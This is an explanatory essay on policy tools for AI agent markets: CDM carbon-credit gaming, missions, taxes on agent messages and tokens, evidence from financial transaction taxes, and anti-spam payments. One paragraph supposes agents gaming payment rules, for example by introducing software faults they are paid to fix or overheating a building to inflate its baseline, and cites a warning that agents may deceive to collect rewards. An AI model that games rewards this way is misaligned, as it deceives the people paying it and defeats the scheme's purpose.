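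Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, each for a tonne of carbon dioxide. A factory with a typical waste rate of 3% produced 0.03 kg of HFC-23 for every kilogram of refrigerant, and destroying it earned 0.03 × 11,700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.351 credits, or €3.51 at €10 a credit. Destroying that gas cost about €0.09, and a kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60, so the waste was worth more than twice as much as the product. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 HFC-23 projects had earned 540 million credits by July 2015. Projects of this type received about a third of all the credits the CDM issued.

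Regulators saw the danger and excluded new factories, capped the waste rate they would credit at 3%, and based each factory's limit on its past output. But they announced the programme in 2003 and used production data up to 2004, which gave managers time to raise output and secure a higher limit. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. Russia had weaker oversight under a parallel Kyoto scheme. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's waste rate for SF6, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2% to 16.9% after the plant began claiming credits.

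Whether the CDM projects raised total emissions is disputed. Suppose a factory can earn 100 credits a year but would have emitted only 80 tonnes without the scheme. Then 20 credits are unearned, and whoever buys them can pollute more. If the factory would instead have grown and emitted 120 tonnes, it gets no credit for 20 of the tonnes it destroys. Munnings and colleagues estimate that these two errors nearly cancelled out across 12 factories in China and Mexico, but their result depends on how fast they assume the factories would have grown. Even if they are right, the perverse incentive remained, and strict limits elsewhere in the rules offset its effect on emissions.

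Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, argues that better baselines would not solve the problem. Suppose a factory is profitable only if it receives credits, and the regulator, which would prefer that it not operate, threatens to refuse them. Once the factory is running, refusing the credits means that the gas goes into the air, so the regulator grants them. The owner foresees this and goes ahead. Calel proposes either a regulator that can bind itself to refuse or direct funding for destroying the gas. The exclusion of new factories shows that regulators can hold to some refusals, but direct funding would also have been far cheaper, given the gap between €0.09 and €3.51.

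Agents could exploit the same kind of rule with very little effort. An agent paid for each software fault it repairs can introduce faults. On the campus, the library's agent could overheat the building on the evenings used to set its baseline. The university can make this harder by setting the baseline from meter data recorded before it announced the scheme, and by paying when the whole campus's electricity use stays below a set level instead of for each claimed cut. It would then sometimes pay for low use caused by a mild winter. Both precautions guard against the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may deceive to collect rewards.

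### Five criticisms of missions

*Missions and mission-oriented innovation policy for sustainability* (Kirchherr, Hartley and Tukker, 2023) makes five criticisms of how researchers and governments use the idea of missions. Its main example is the effort to make economies circular by reusing and recycling more materials.

They call the first of these "normativity bias", meaning that researchers ask how to achieve a mission but neglect whether it is a good one. For example, more reuse in the Netherlands could reduce demand for raw materials from poorer countries that depend on exporting them. The best reply is that markets without missions also favour some people over others, and an explicit goal at least gives opponents something to contest. However, the people who stand to lose can contest it only if they have a say, and the foreign suppliers in this example rarely have a vote in the Netherlands.

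The second criticism concerns top-down governance. The Dutch government was a pioneer of planned energy transitions in the early 2000s, yet renewables supplied only 6% of the country's energy in 2017, the second-lowest share in the EU. Kirchherr and colleagues cite the government's close ties to the fossil fuel industry as one explanation. Mazzucato (2017) responds to the general worry about top-down governance in *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy*, arguing that good policy sets a direction from above and lets people experiment below. An agent market suits that division of labour, because the university can pay for lower electricity use without telling the library how to achieve it. But these experiments do little good if the people who set the direction profit from keeping the old one.

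Kirchherr and colleagues use "stakeholder monotony" to mean that missions undervalue businesses and communities that act without government. There is a fairly strong reply to this criticism, since citizens and charities already issue community currencies and nothing prevents a housing cooperative from starting its own mission. People without agents would still need another way to take part.

Governments also tend to pick winners. Kirchherr and colleagues cite research showing that funding committees avoid risky ideas and prefer those that already have momentum. Defenders answer that a mission should pick "the willing" and pay for outcomes, whoever delivers them. The vaccine commitment did this by opening its contracts to any firm whose product met the specification. However, Kremer and colleagues warn that firms may lobby for a specification that fits their own product and excludes a rival's,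 in which case the government would still be picking a winner when it writes the specification.

The last criticism is about unintended effects. In one study of people sharing boats, about 20% of the potential cut in emissions was lost because users spent the money they saved on other things that caused emissions. Small trials are the natural answer because they reveal some of these effects before they spread, but they may miss effects that appear only at scale, such as a change in market prices.

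Kirchherr and colleagues also observe that the usual examples of success, such as Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccines, had narrow goals, and they doubt these are good models for transforming a whole economy. This favours modest missions for agents. A campus grid is closer to Apollo than to a circular economy, because everyone can tell whether it has met its target.

### Who chooses, and what happens to people who disagree

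Tomašev and colleagues say that a mission should come from consensus and democratic processes, with active involvement from public bodies, but don't specify which processes. A legislature is the obvious choice for a national mission. On a campus, it could be a council that includes the staff and students whose rooms will be colder. Letting the technology's supplier choose would be a mistake, because the supplier has an interest in goals that its agents can already meet. Political incentives also favour easy targets. Kremer and colleagues note that firms with a nearly finished product lobby hardest, and that politicians gain little from successes that come after they leave office. Demos Helsinki's *Missions for Governance* (2022) warns of "mission-washing", in which governments adopt a story of transformation but achieve little.

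Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values need different procedures. If somebody doubts that the library saved 200 kilowatt-hours, an independent auditor can check the meter and the baseline. The council has to decide if somebody thinks the library should not be colder at all, because an audit cannot settle that. Principals who object to the mission can keep their agents out of it, but a student in a cold reading room cannot opt out of the temperature. That student needs the 19°C minimum and a way to complain when the building falls below it.

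Running several missions at once would give dissenters more room. Each person could get the same number of credits to divide among the missions, or a funder could match people's contributions by a formula such as quadratic funding. An expiry date would also give opponents a regular chance to end a mission. Short terms discourage suppliers, who invest only if they trust the promise to last, so vaccine makers received ten-year contracts. Software suppliers don't need to build new factories, so a campus could probably put its mission to a vote every year without driving them away.

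## What happens when every trade or message between agents is taxed?

Unlike missions, which pay agents for useful work, taxes can charge them for harm. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an action does to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Taxes on each trade or message between AI agents are still proposals. The closest evidence comes from stock markets, where algorithms already trade with one another at high speed and several countries have charged for trades, messages or cancelled orders.

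### Setting the rate

Suppose an agent sends *n* messages to a hotel's booking system. They are worth *B*(*n*) to its principal, cost *c* each to send, and do harm *H*(*n*) to other users by slowing the system down. Write *B′*(*n*) for the value of one more message and *H′*(*n*) for the harm it does. The agent stops when another message is worth only what it costs to send:

*B′*(*n*) = *c*

For everyone taken together, the best number of messages is the one that makes *B*(*n*) − *cn* − *H*(*n*) as large as possible, which happens where

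*B′*(*n*) = *c* + *H′*(*n*)

A tax of *t* per message makes the agent stop where *B′*(*n*) = *c* + *t*. The agent sends the best number of messages if *t* equals *H′*(*n*), the harm done by one more message, at that number.

For example, suppose the *n*th message is worth 1 − *n*/1,000 cents to the principal, costs nothing to send, and does 0.2 cents of harm. Without a tax the agent sends 1,000 messages, and with a tax of 0.2 cents it sends 800. The principal gives up 20 cents of benefit from the last 200 messages, while other users avoid 40 cents of harm. The principal also pays 160 cents in tax, but that money goes to whoever collects it and is not lost. Some harm remains because the agent still sends the first 800 messages, which are worth more than the harm they do.

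The right tax is easy to calculate once the harm from a trade or message is known, but that harm is hard to estimate. A message to an idle server at 4 a.m. harms almost nobody, while the same message during a rush may delay thousands of people, so a flat rate will be too high at one time and too low at another. If the server crashes above a certain load, a limit on messages is safer than a tax, since a small error in the rate could let through too many. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues concede that estimating the cost and risk of complex chains of actions in advance may be beyond current capabilities.

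### Three things to tax

The simplest tax base is the value traded. A 0.1% tax on a $1,000 hotel booking takes $1, whether the two agents exchanged 20 messages or 100,000. This tax can raise money, but it gives nobody a reason to haggle less.

A tax on each message charges agents more the more messages they send. At $0.001 a message, an agent would pay 2 cents to send 20 messages in a negotiation and $100 to send a barrage of 100,000. But the tax also falls on useful messages, and it is large relative to tiny purchases. Buying data through the x402 protocol takes about four messages (a request, a price, a payment and the data), so the tax would be 0.4 cents. That is 4% of a ten-cent purchase and 40% of a one-cent purchase, and most agent payments on Coinbase's blockchain are for ten cents or less. Agents could also reduce their tax by packing 20 offers into one long message. This would reduce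 the harm if the problem is the number of connections, but not if the recipient still has to process every offer. Taxing tokens would account for message length, but it would create other problems.

The narrowest tax base is waste, meaning offers that an agent withdraws, queries it repeats, or text that duplicates existing text. Taxing waste targets the harm most directly, but it requires a definition that agents cannot easily get around by complying only technically.

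Tomašev and colleagues propose one measure of each of the last two kinds. The first is a fee for writing to a shared database, meant to keep agents from filling it with redundant text. Software compares the meaning of each new entry with that of verified entries. An agent pays a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that is new and verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some redundancy is useful, so each application would need its own way to estimate what information is worth. For example, a second source that independently confirms a fact is useful, but it looks much like a copy. An invented fact looks new, so the fee would encourage fabrication unless the database checks entries before granting the lower rate.

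Their other proposal is a micro-tax on interactions between agents, which would discourage brute-force negotiation, rapid repeated queries and attempts to probe other systems for weaknesses. They suggest it tentatively and say it has risks and downsides. They model it on the financial transaction tax, often called a Tobin tax after the economist James Tobin, which takes a small percentage of the price when somebody buys shares or similar assets.

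### How a sales tax accumulates along a chain

Taxing the value of every sale also causes a problem when agents specialise. Suppose five agents produce a market report in sequence, each adding $20 of value and selling the result to the next.

| Agent | Buys for | Sells for | 1% tax on sales | 1% tax on value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
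| 3 | $40 | $60 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 4 | $60 | $80 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| 5 | $80 | $100 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | | $300 | $3.00 | $1.00 |

If five agents work on a report in turn, each adding $20 of value and charging its buyer for all the work so far, the finished report sells for $100 but the invoices total $300, because the first agent's $20 appears in all five. A 1% tax on every sale then collects $3, while a single firm that does all the work sends one $100 invoice and pays $1.

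The tax rewards merging. If one company buys all five agents, the agents can do the same work without invoicing each other, and the tax falls by two thirds. A large platform with its own agents for every step would gain an advantage over independent specialists, although it does no less harm. The merger also removes four transactions that a supervisor could have seen.

A value-added tax avoids the problem. Each seller charges tax on its sale and deducts the tax it paid on its purchases. The second agent owes 40 cents on its $40 sale, deducts the 20 cents it paid to the first agent, and pays the remaining 20 cents. The total tax is $1 however many firms share the work. Buyers also want accurate invoices because they need them to claim the deduction. The tax is vulnerable to fake invoices, though, and an operator that can set up supplier agents at almost no cost can produce many of them.

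Deductions make sense for a tax meant to raise revenue, but they would defeat the purpose of a Pigouvian tax on messages, because each message that slows a shared system does its own harm. If five separate agents send more messages than one firm would, they should pay more tax.

### The French tax on shares

France began taxing purchases of shares in large French companies on 1 August 2012, at 0.2% of the price. Economists who supported the tax expected it to drive out people who trade on noise, making prices steadier and more accurate. Opponents expected it to reduce liquidity, the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price.

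Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, tested both views by comparing taxed shares with similar untaxed ones before and after the tax began. Trading in the taxed shares fell by about 10% overall. The most heavily traded shares, which belonged to a scheme that pays fast traders to quote prices, changed little. Trading in the others fell by 20%, and their market quality declined significantly. Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign that the tax had improved markets by driving out the wrong traders, although ownership shifted toward investors who hold shares for longer.

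High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms may hold a share for less than a second, cut their activity by 35%. The tax barely applied to them, because it applies only to a trader's purchases, net of sales, at the end of the day. It affected them indirectly because the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened and made their trades less profitable, and other people made fewer trades for them to profit from.

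The lasting effect may be smaller. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, point out that parliament passed the tax in March, so investors had months to buy before it took effect, and some of the drop in August was trading that had moved forward to July. After separating out these short-run effects, they estimate a lasting fall in trading of 10 to 14% for the less liquid shares, which is not statistically significant in their main analysis, and no significant fall for the most liquid. The average fall across all taxed shares is about 3%. They also find weak evidence that prices became slightly less volatile in the long run. The effect is larger in thinly traded shares in both studies, which differ mostly on its size.

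These mild results come from a tax with very large exemptions. In *The Financial Transaction Tax*, Capelle-Blancard (2017), who supports such taxes, estimates that 80 to 90% of share trading in France and Britain escapes them, because traders open and close most positions within a day. France also exempts market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times. According to Eichfelder and colleagues, one purpose of that exemption is to stop the tax from accumulating as a share passes through intermediaries. The ECB (2013) found no significant lasting change in spreads or volatility, and attributed this to the same exemption. The French results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a micro-tax on every interaction, including those of intermediaries.

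France has since raised the rate twice, to 0.3% in 2017 and 0.4% in April 2025. *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), a study by the French financial industry association AMAFI, found that trading in taxed shares fell after the second increase, while trading remained higher in other European markets and in smaller, untaxed French companies. Spreads and volatility stayed in line with those in other countries. The effect of the increase is hard to isolate because it came days before the United States announced sweeping tariffs. AMAFI's members also have an interest in a lower rate.

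### How traders avoided the taxes

A badly designed transaction tax can easily fail. In the 1980s, Sweden taxed trades made through Swedish brokers, so investors used brokers elsewhere. By the end of the decade, more than half of the trading in large Swedish companies' shares had moved to London. Britain's stamp duty, which dates from 1694, applies to British companies' shares no matter who trades them or where. Capelle-Blancard reports that collecting each pound of revenue from it costs 0.02 pence.

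France copied the British principle in 2012, and Italy followed in March 2013. Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, found no significant movement of trading abroad in either case. Instead, some investors paid less tax by buying before it began or trading less often afterwards, and others changed where they traded. In the first year, Italy taxed trades on exchanges at 0.12% and private deals between dealers at 0.22%, and private deals fell by 85% relative to Spain. France taxed both at the same rate, and private deals there fell by 45% but recovered within about a month.

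Investors could also replace the share with a contract for difference, which pays the change in a share's price without anyone buying the share. France did not tax these contracts, and Italy delayed its tax on them until September 2013. Coelho had no data on how many people used them. Share trading on the Milan exchange fell by about a further 20% in June, around the time newspapers reported the delay, but this is at best suggestive evidence that investors switched to these contracts.

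Italy collected only about €200 million of an expected €1 billion, and France about €250 million of an expected €530 million. Coelho estimates that traders' responses account for 55 to 59% of the two shortfalls. But Italy also used a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in tax rates to move trading out of private deals and onto exchanges, which are more transparent and more closely regulated.

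Italy has since widened this difference by doubling both rates on 1 January 2026, to 0.2% on exchanges and 0.4% elsewhere, according to Clearstream (2026), a company that settles securities trades. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, put the expected extra revenue at €337.3 million.

### Charging for messages and cancelled orders

Trading algorithms often place orders and withdraw them almost at once, much as an AI agent might send thousands of offers it does not expect anyone to accept. France introduced a tax on this behaviour alongside its tax on shares. According to the Tax Policy Center, the tax applies to algorithms that change or cancel orders within half a second. Traders can change or cancel up to 80% of the orders they send each day without paying, and are taxed 0.01% of the value of any changed or cancelled orders above that share.

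The French government estimated that the tax raised no revenue in 2012, according to *The impact of the French financial transaction tax on HFT activities and market quality* (Veryzhenko, Harb and colleagues, 2017). A Pigouvian tax can raise nothing and still succeed if it persuades people to stop the harmful behaviour, but that did not happen here. Eichfelder and colleagues explain that the tax covered only traders with headquarters in France and was easy to avoid, and they cite Colliard and Hoffmann's finding that it had no visible effect on trading. The law also exempts market makers, who send many of the orders.

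Italy's version has a lower threshold, applying when more than 60% of an algorithm's orders in a share are cancellations or changes. The rate was initially 0.02% and has been 0.04% since January 2026. In April 2012, a year before the levy, the Milan exchange began to penalise firms that sent more than 100 orders for each completed trade. Each excess order cost between €0.01 and €0.025, up to €1,000 a day per firm. A firm reached that ceiling after 40,000 to 100,000 excess orders and paid nothing for any more that day. The Pigouvian rule requires a charge on each additional message, but the ceiling removed it for the firms that sent the most.

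*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) compared Italian shares with German ones over three years and found that neither the penalties nor the taxes meaningfully affected liquidity or volatility. An earlier study had found that the penalties reduced trading, but it covered only two months on either side of their introduction, and the effect disappears over a longer period. The 0.02% levy began on the same day as the tax on shares, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Coelho, by contrast, estimates that high-frequency traders responded very strongly to such levies, but this estimate depends on assumptions about their market share and trading costs. It also fits poorly with a French tax that nobody paid.

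Canada ran the closest real test of a charge on every message. In April 2012, the regulator that monitors its stock markets began to recover part of its costs by charging for each order, change, cancellation and trade, with no free allowance. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, put the charge at about $0.00022 a message, less than a quarter of the $0.001 in the example above. Messages fell by about 30% from March to April. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that messages from high-frequency traders fell by about 20%. Traders did not know the rate in advance, which Malinova and colleagues think helps explain why such a small charge had such a large effect.

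Spreads also rose by 9%. A market maker has to update its prices whenever news arrives, or somebody will trade with it at an outdated price. When updates cost money, it makes fewer of them and protects itself by quoting a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. Large institutions paid more to trade as a result. Small investors paid no more when they accepted somebody else's price, but their own standing offers became less profitable. The charge reduced message traffic, but many of the messages it removed had been keeping prices up to date.

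### What carries over to goods and services

The Canadian result probably applies to AI agents, because its cause has little to do with shares. A hotel's agent that pays for every message will update its prices and vacancies less often, so buyers' agents will more often try to book rooms that are already taken. A free allowance for each negotiation would protect ordinary updates, but it would have to belong to the principal, because if every agent had its own, an operator could split a flood of messages among a thousand agents.

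The indirect losses in France should also occur in agent markets. A tax on shoppers' agents that exempts comparison services will still reduce those services' business if the agents make fewer requests. Services that cover rare goods are the most exposed because they already have few customers. This is an inference from one stock market, and a service with no close substitute might lose very little.

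The effects of share-trading taxes on volatility and holding periods do not apply to purchases such as hotel nights, because investors buy the same share many times, whereas a guest uses a hotel night once. The French tax spares most share trading by netting purchases against sales. Netting would not reduce the guest's tax, but it would reduce the tax on an agent that buys and resells computing time all day.

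A tax on agents will be harder to collect. A central depository, Euroclear France, collects the French tax, which applies to a list of 121 companies that the authorities publish each year. Agents that exchange messages have no such depository and no agreed definition of a message. The British principle still works for anything with a fixed location, because a government can tax a hotel stay where the hotel is or a laptop where the buyer receives it. But two programs that sell each other data can move to another country in minutes, so a tax based on server location would repeat Sweden's mistake. They could also swap data and report no sale, and capable agents might find many other loopholes.

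A government could use the tax more modestly by setting two rates, as Italy did, and charging less for trades on platforms that keep proper records than for trades elsewhere. This would give agents a reason to stay where supervisors can see them. It works only if the government can detect the trades elsewhere, as Italy largely could with its dealers.

Platform owners can impose many message charges without government involvement. Euronext, the London Stock Exchange and Deutsche Börse all voluntarily introduced penalties for excessive orders to keep traffic from slowing their systems. The owner of a booking system or a shared database has the same reason to charge for overuse, and can measure the load far better than a tax office. A public tax is more useful where the harm falls on people who are not the platform's customers, as when a crash spreads from one agent market to the next.

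## Should the tax fall on computation instead of trades?

Two agents can trade or exchange messages unnoticed, but they need computing power to do it. Many get that power from a few large companies, which usually bill for language models by the token, a unit of text that averages a little less than an English word. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for taxing those tokens, but it is a research agenda and reports no trial.

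### How a token tax would work

The tax would be a percentage of what an AI company bills for inference, which means running a model to produce answers. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without their own AI companies would also gain revenue. Companies below a revenue threshold would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt sales to other businesses and tax only final consumption, such as a traveller's subscription to a booking assistant.

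A company could cheat by reporting too few tokens. Many models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and only the company can see how long it is. The company could also secretly run a cheaper model, or choose among several valid ways to divide the same text into tokens. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud provider, which owns the computers, act as auditor. Cloud providers already record how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of work. The audit has three stages, and the provider moves to the next only if the one before it fails:

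1. **Black-box count.** The provider checks the reported tokens against its own logs, without access to the model's inner workings.
2. **Norm-based rate.** The provider identifies the model and charges for the number of tokens that such a model uses in an average run. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, which uses norm taxes against evasion.
3. **White-box audit.** The law requires the company to show an outside auditor how the model generated its output.

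Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the black-box count or the norm-based rate. For now the tax would depend on white-box audits, which are harder to legislate because they expose trade secrets. A norm-based rate would also weaken the incentive to use fewer tokens, because a company would owe the same for a short answer as for a long one. A company that owns both the model and the cloud would be auditing itself.

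Token counts matter less, however, if the tax is a percentage of the bill. A tax office can audit invoices, as it does for a sales tax, without knowing how many tokens were used. It needs a token count mainly when no invoice shows what the tokens were worth, as with a free service or a flat monthly subscription.

### What the tax would miss

Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and some languages need more tokens than others. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in another language, speakers of the other language pay twice the price and twice the tax. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for languages. Differences between models worry them less, because the tax would reward companies for using tokens efficiently. But a fixed charge per token would also reward a company for simply making its tokens longer. A tax set as a percentage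 of the price would avoid this.

Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where nobody bills them for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, and chips that report how their owners use them. The exemption for businesses makes the problem smaller. A firm that runs a model for its own operations would owe nothing anyway, and if it sells AI services to consumers, the government can tax those sales. The tax would mainly miss households that run their own agents, and a worldwide chip registry is a heavy-handed way to reach them.

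A company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers abroad, because the tax depends on where the customer is. The seller therefore has to know the customer's location, but an agent that bought inference through the x402 payment protocol would give no billing address.

### Operations, electricity or profits

A government could instead tax floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit but consider them a poor guide to economic value. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer then halves the operations this takes. The FLOP tax would halve even though the code replaces as much human work as before. Irwin and colleagues say that the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage tax, and the amount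 owed would fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from July, compare several other places to put the tax.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or AI services sold | Paid use of models | Training, and models that firms run for themselves |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Training and use | Firms that build their own data centres |
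| Data-centre electricity | All computing at the site | Computing that moves elsewhere |
| Company profits | Gains from AI | Unprofitable firms, and profits moved abroad |

A government could extend the tax on computing to data centres that firms build for themselves. It would have to charge by quantity, such as hours of server time, because there is no sale to take a percentage of. Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it, although it is hard to separate the power used for AI from the power used for other computing. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. An electricity tax suits harms like higher power bills for neighbours, but it does little about agents' conduct, because an agent that jams a booking system would owe the same tax as one that uses the same amount of power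 to forecast the weather.

A tax on profits is even less closely tied to conduct, and it is currently an unreliable source of revenue. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Faivre and Cen conclude that taxes close to a harmful activity are better for correcting it, while taxes on profits or revenue are better for redistributing gains or paying for oversight.

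### Why economists would exempt businesses

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the case for taxing only final use. If AI does most of the work, wages become a small share of income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise. If wages were 5% of output, even a 100% tax would raise at most 5% of output. As long as people do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, which reaches spending whether the money came from wages or from capital. A token tax can be part of this if it exempts businesses, so that it falls only on final use.

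The exemption rests on production efficiency, a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Suppose a firm can produce a report with $10 of tokens or with $10.50 of other resources. A 10% tax on tokens raises their cost to $11, so the firm switches. The government collects nothing, and the economy wastes 50 cents on every report. A tax on the finished report would be the same whichever method the firm used, so the firm would keep the cheaper one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that taxes on AI inputs accumulate with each stage of production, as a sales tax does in a chain of agents.

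This argument is about raising revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood say their paper does not analyse taxes meant to change behaviour. If a business's tokens harm outsiders, the ordinary Pigouvian case for taxing them still applies. Korinek and Lockwood also cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that taxing technology that replaces workers can be worth some inefficiency when redistribution is costly, because the tax encourages firms to develop tools that make workers more productive.

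The exemption for business purchases fits awkwardly with Irwin and colleagues' aim of removing the tax advantage that firms gain by replacing workers with AI. Their tax would not apply when a firm buys AI to replace its call centre.

### Little effect on how agents behave

The exemption would cover most trade between agents. When a traveller's agent books a hotel room, the traveller pays tax on that agent's tokens. The hotel's booking agent and the service that sells data on vacancies both work for businesses, so their tokens are exempt. If five agents produce a market report for a company, none of their tokens are taxed.

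Because only the traveller's side pays, the tax would slightly favour sellers in negotiations. Irwin and colleagues also warn that higher prices could push out users who can barely afford AI. Faivre and Cen address the general worry that businesses will pass costs on to customers. They reply that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, because people then buy less of whatever does the harm. That defence holds only if the price rises with the harm.

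A tax on tokens does this badly, even without exemptions. If tokens cost $5 per million, a 200-token offer to a hotel costs 0.1 cents to write, and a 10% tax adds 0.01 cents. If each extra message does 0.2 cents of harm, as in the earlier example of a booking system, the tax is a twentieth of what it should be. A rate of 200% would match the harm, but it would also triple the price of translation, tutoring and everything else people do with a model. Some of the most harmful acts use very few tokens. A hotel's pricing agent can match a rival's inflated price in a reply of five tokens, while an agent that summarises a novel may process more than 100,000.

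A tax on final use would also miss agents that own assets and spend money for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which such agents absorb much of the economy's output and people consume little of it. They would then tax the agents' capital directly, and they treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, because taking more now leaves less capital to grow.

In their simplest model, the government takes a share *τ* of the AI's capital each year and gives it to people, who value welfare next year at *β* times welfare this year. After *t* years the capital is smaller than it would otherwise have been by a factor of (1 − *τ*)^*t*. If people's welfare is the logarithm of what they consume, the part of total welfare that depends on the tax is

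ln(*τ*)/(1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *β*)²

This is largest when the tax rate *τ* equals 1 − *β*, so with *β* = 0.96 the best rate is 4% a year, however productive the AI is. The best rate is higher if extra consumption loses its value faster as people grow richer, reaching about 11% in one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples. The model assumes that a government could still collect taxes from systems that own all the capital, which is far from certain in the disempowerment scenarios that motivate the tax.

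### Rates that follow wages or harm

Since nobody knows whether AI will lower or raise wages, Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose a national sales tax on AI use that would increase when real wages fall and become a subsidy when real wages rise. An independent labour-market body would set the rate. In their extension of a standard model of automation, a fixed tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers causes large losses if AI instead makes them more productive. Of the policies they compared, only the adjustable tax improved welfare in both cases. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers’ Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, use a different trigger, taxing AI once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work.

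Wages also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so the independent body would have to estimate how much of each change AI had caused. And everyone would pay the same rate, whether their agents cheat customers or serve them well.

*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead to vary the tax rate with each system's conduct. The law would treat an autonomous system as a legal person, and its owner would place it in a separate company with no other assets. The tax rate on the system's income would depend on an index of harm, based on measures such as how often it makes false statements or how much copyrighted work it uses. The owner would assess the harm, and the US tax authority would audit the result. Avi-Yonah and colleagues prefer this to lawsuits, which are slow and too expensive for most victims.

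For agents, the index might use the share of purchases that customers dispute. If a system earns $10 million a year, cutting its tax rate from 30% to 10% saves the owner $2 million, a much stronger incentive than a fraction of a cent per message. But a system with no income would owe no tax, however harmful it is, and an owner could put the system in a separate company and reduce its income by charging it high licence fees. That company would also have little money for victims to claim if they sued. The index would also be subject to Goodhart's law, since owners could improve their scores without reducing harm. Faivre and Cen warn of similar gaming for tax breaks tied to safety benchmarks, which a firm may pass while barely changing the underlying risk. They also doubt that governments should price harms such as discrimination at all, since a price implies that some amount is acceptable.

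### Bills in Congress

By June 2026, progressives in Congress were proposing taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Two bills followed, and both were still proposals in early autumn.

Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced H.R. 10044 in August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise as it increases. This is a cruder version of Choi and Connell's rule, with no subsidy. At the starting rates, a company would pay the token charge only if its tokens were worth more than 1.5 times that revenue, which might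 happen if it gave most of its service away. Other companies would pay the revenue charge, and the government would not need to count their tokens.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*). Leahey (2026) criticises its tax base, "computational processing", which the bill measures in units of 10 kilobytes of data. One unit holds roughly 1,700 English words, while a typical two-megabyte phone photo takes up 200 units. If the bill treats all data alike, a company would owe 200 times as much when its agent looks at one photo of a hotel room as when it reads a 1,700-word negotiation over the price.

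## Can charging for attention stop agents from flooding people with messages?

A tax on tokens or data costs the sender of short messages almost nothing, even if thousands of people have to stop and read them. Another approach makes strangers pay for a recipient's attention. Computer scientists and economists developed this idea for email spam, which resembles a flood of messages from AI agents because sending is nearly free and most of the burden falls on the recipient. Much of the evidence therefore comes from email in the 2000s, but software projects have recently faced floods of AI-written reports.

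### Puzzles, payments and bonds

Recipients can require senders to use computing time on each message instead of paying money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this in 1992, and the cryptographer Adam Back independently proposed the best-known version in 1997. In that version, described in *Hashcash* (Back 2002), the sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number. It runs the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The computer keeps changing the number and trying again until the string begins with, say, 20 zeros. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so this takes about a million tries on average, but the recipient's computer can check the answer with a single calculation. Because the line includes the address, the sender has to solve a new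 puzzle for each recipient. The recipient keeps a list of used answers so that nobody can use one twice.

Senders can also pay with money. The recipient sets a price, perhaps 5 cents, and the mail system delivers a stranger's message only if the payment comes with it. The payment goes to the recipient, whereas a micro-tax would go to a government or market operator.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) describes a bond, a refundable payment that a stranger deposits with a message. The recipient announces the amount in advance and, after reading the message, either keeps the money or returns it. The recipient can also exempt the sender from future bonds. A sender who expects the message to be welcome risks little, but a spammer expects to lose nearly every bond.

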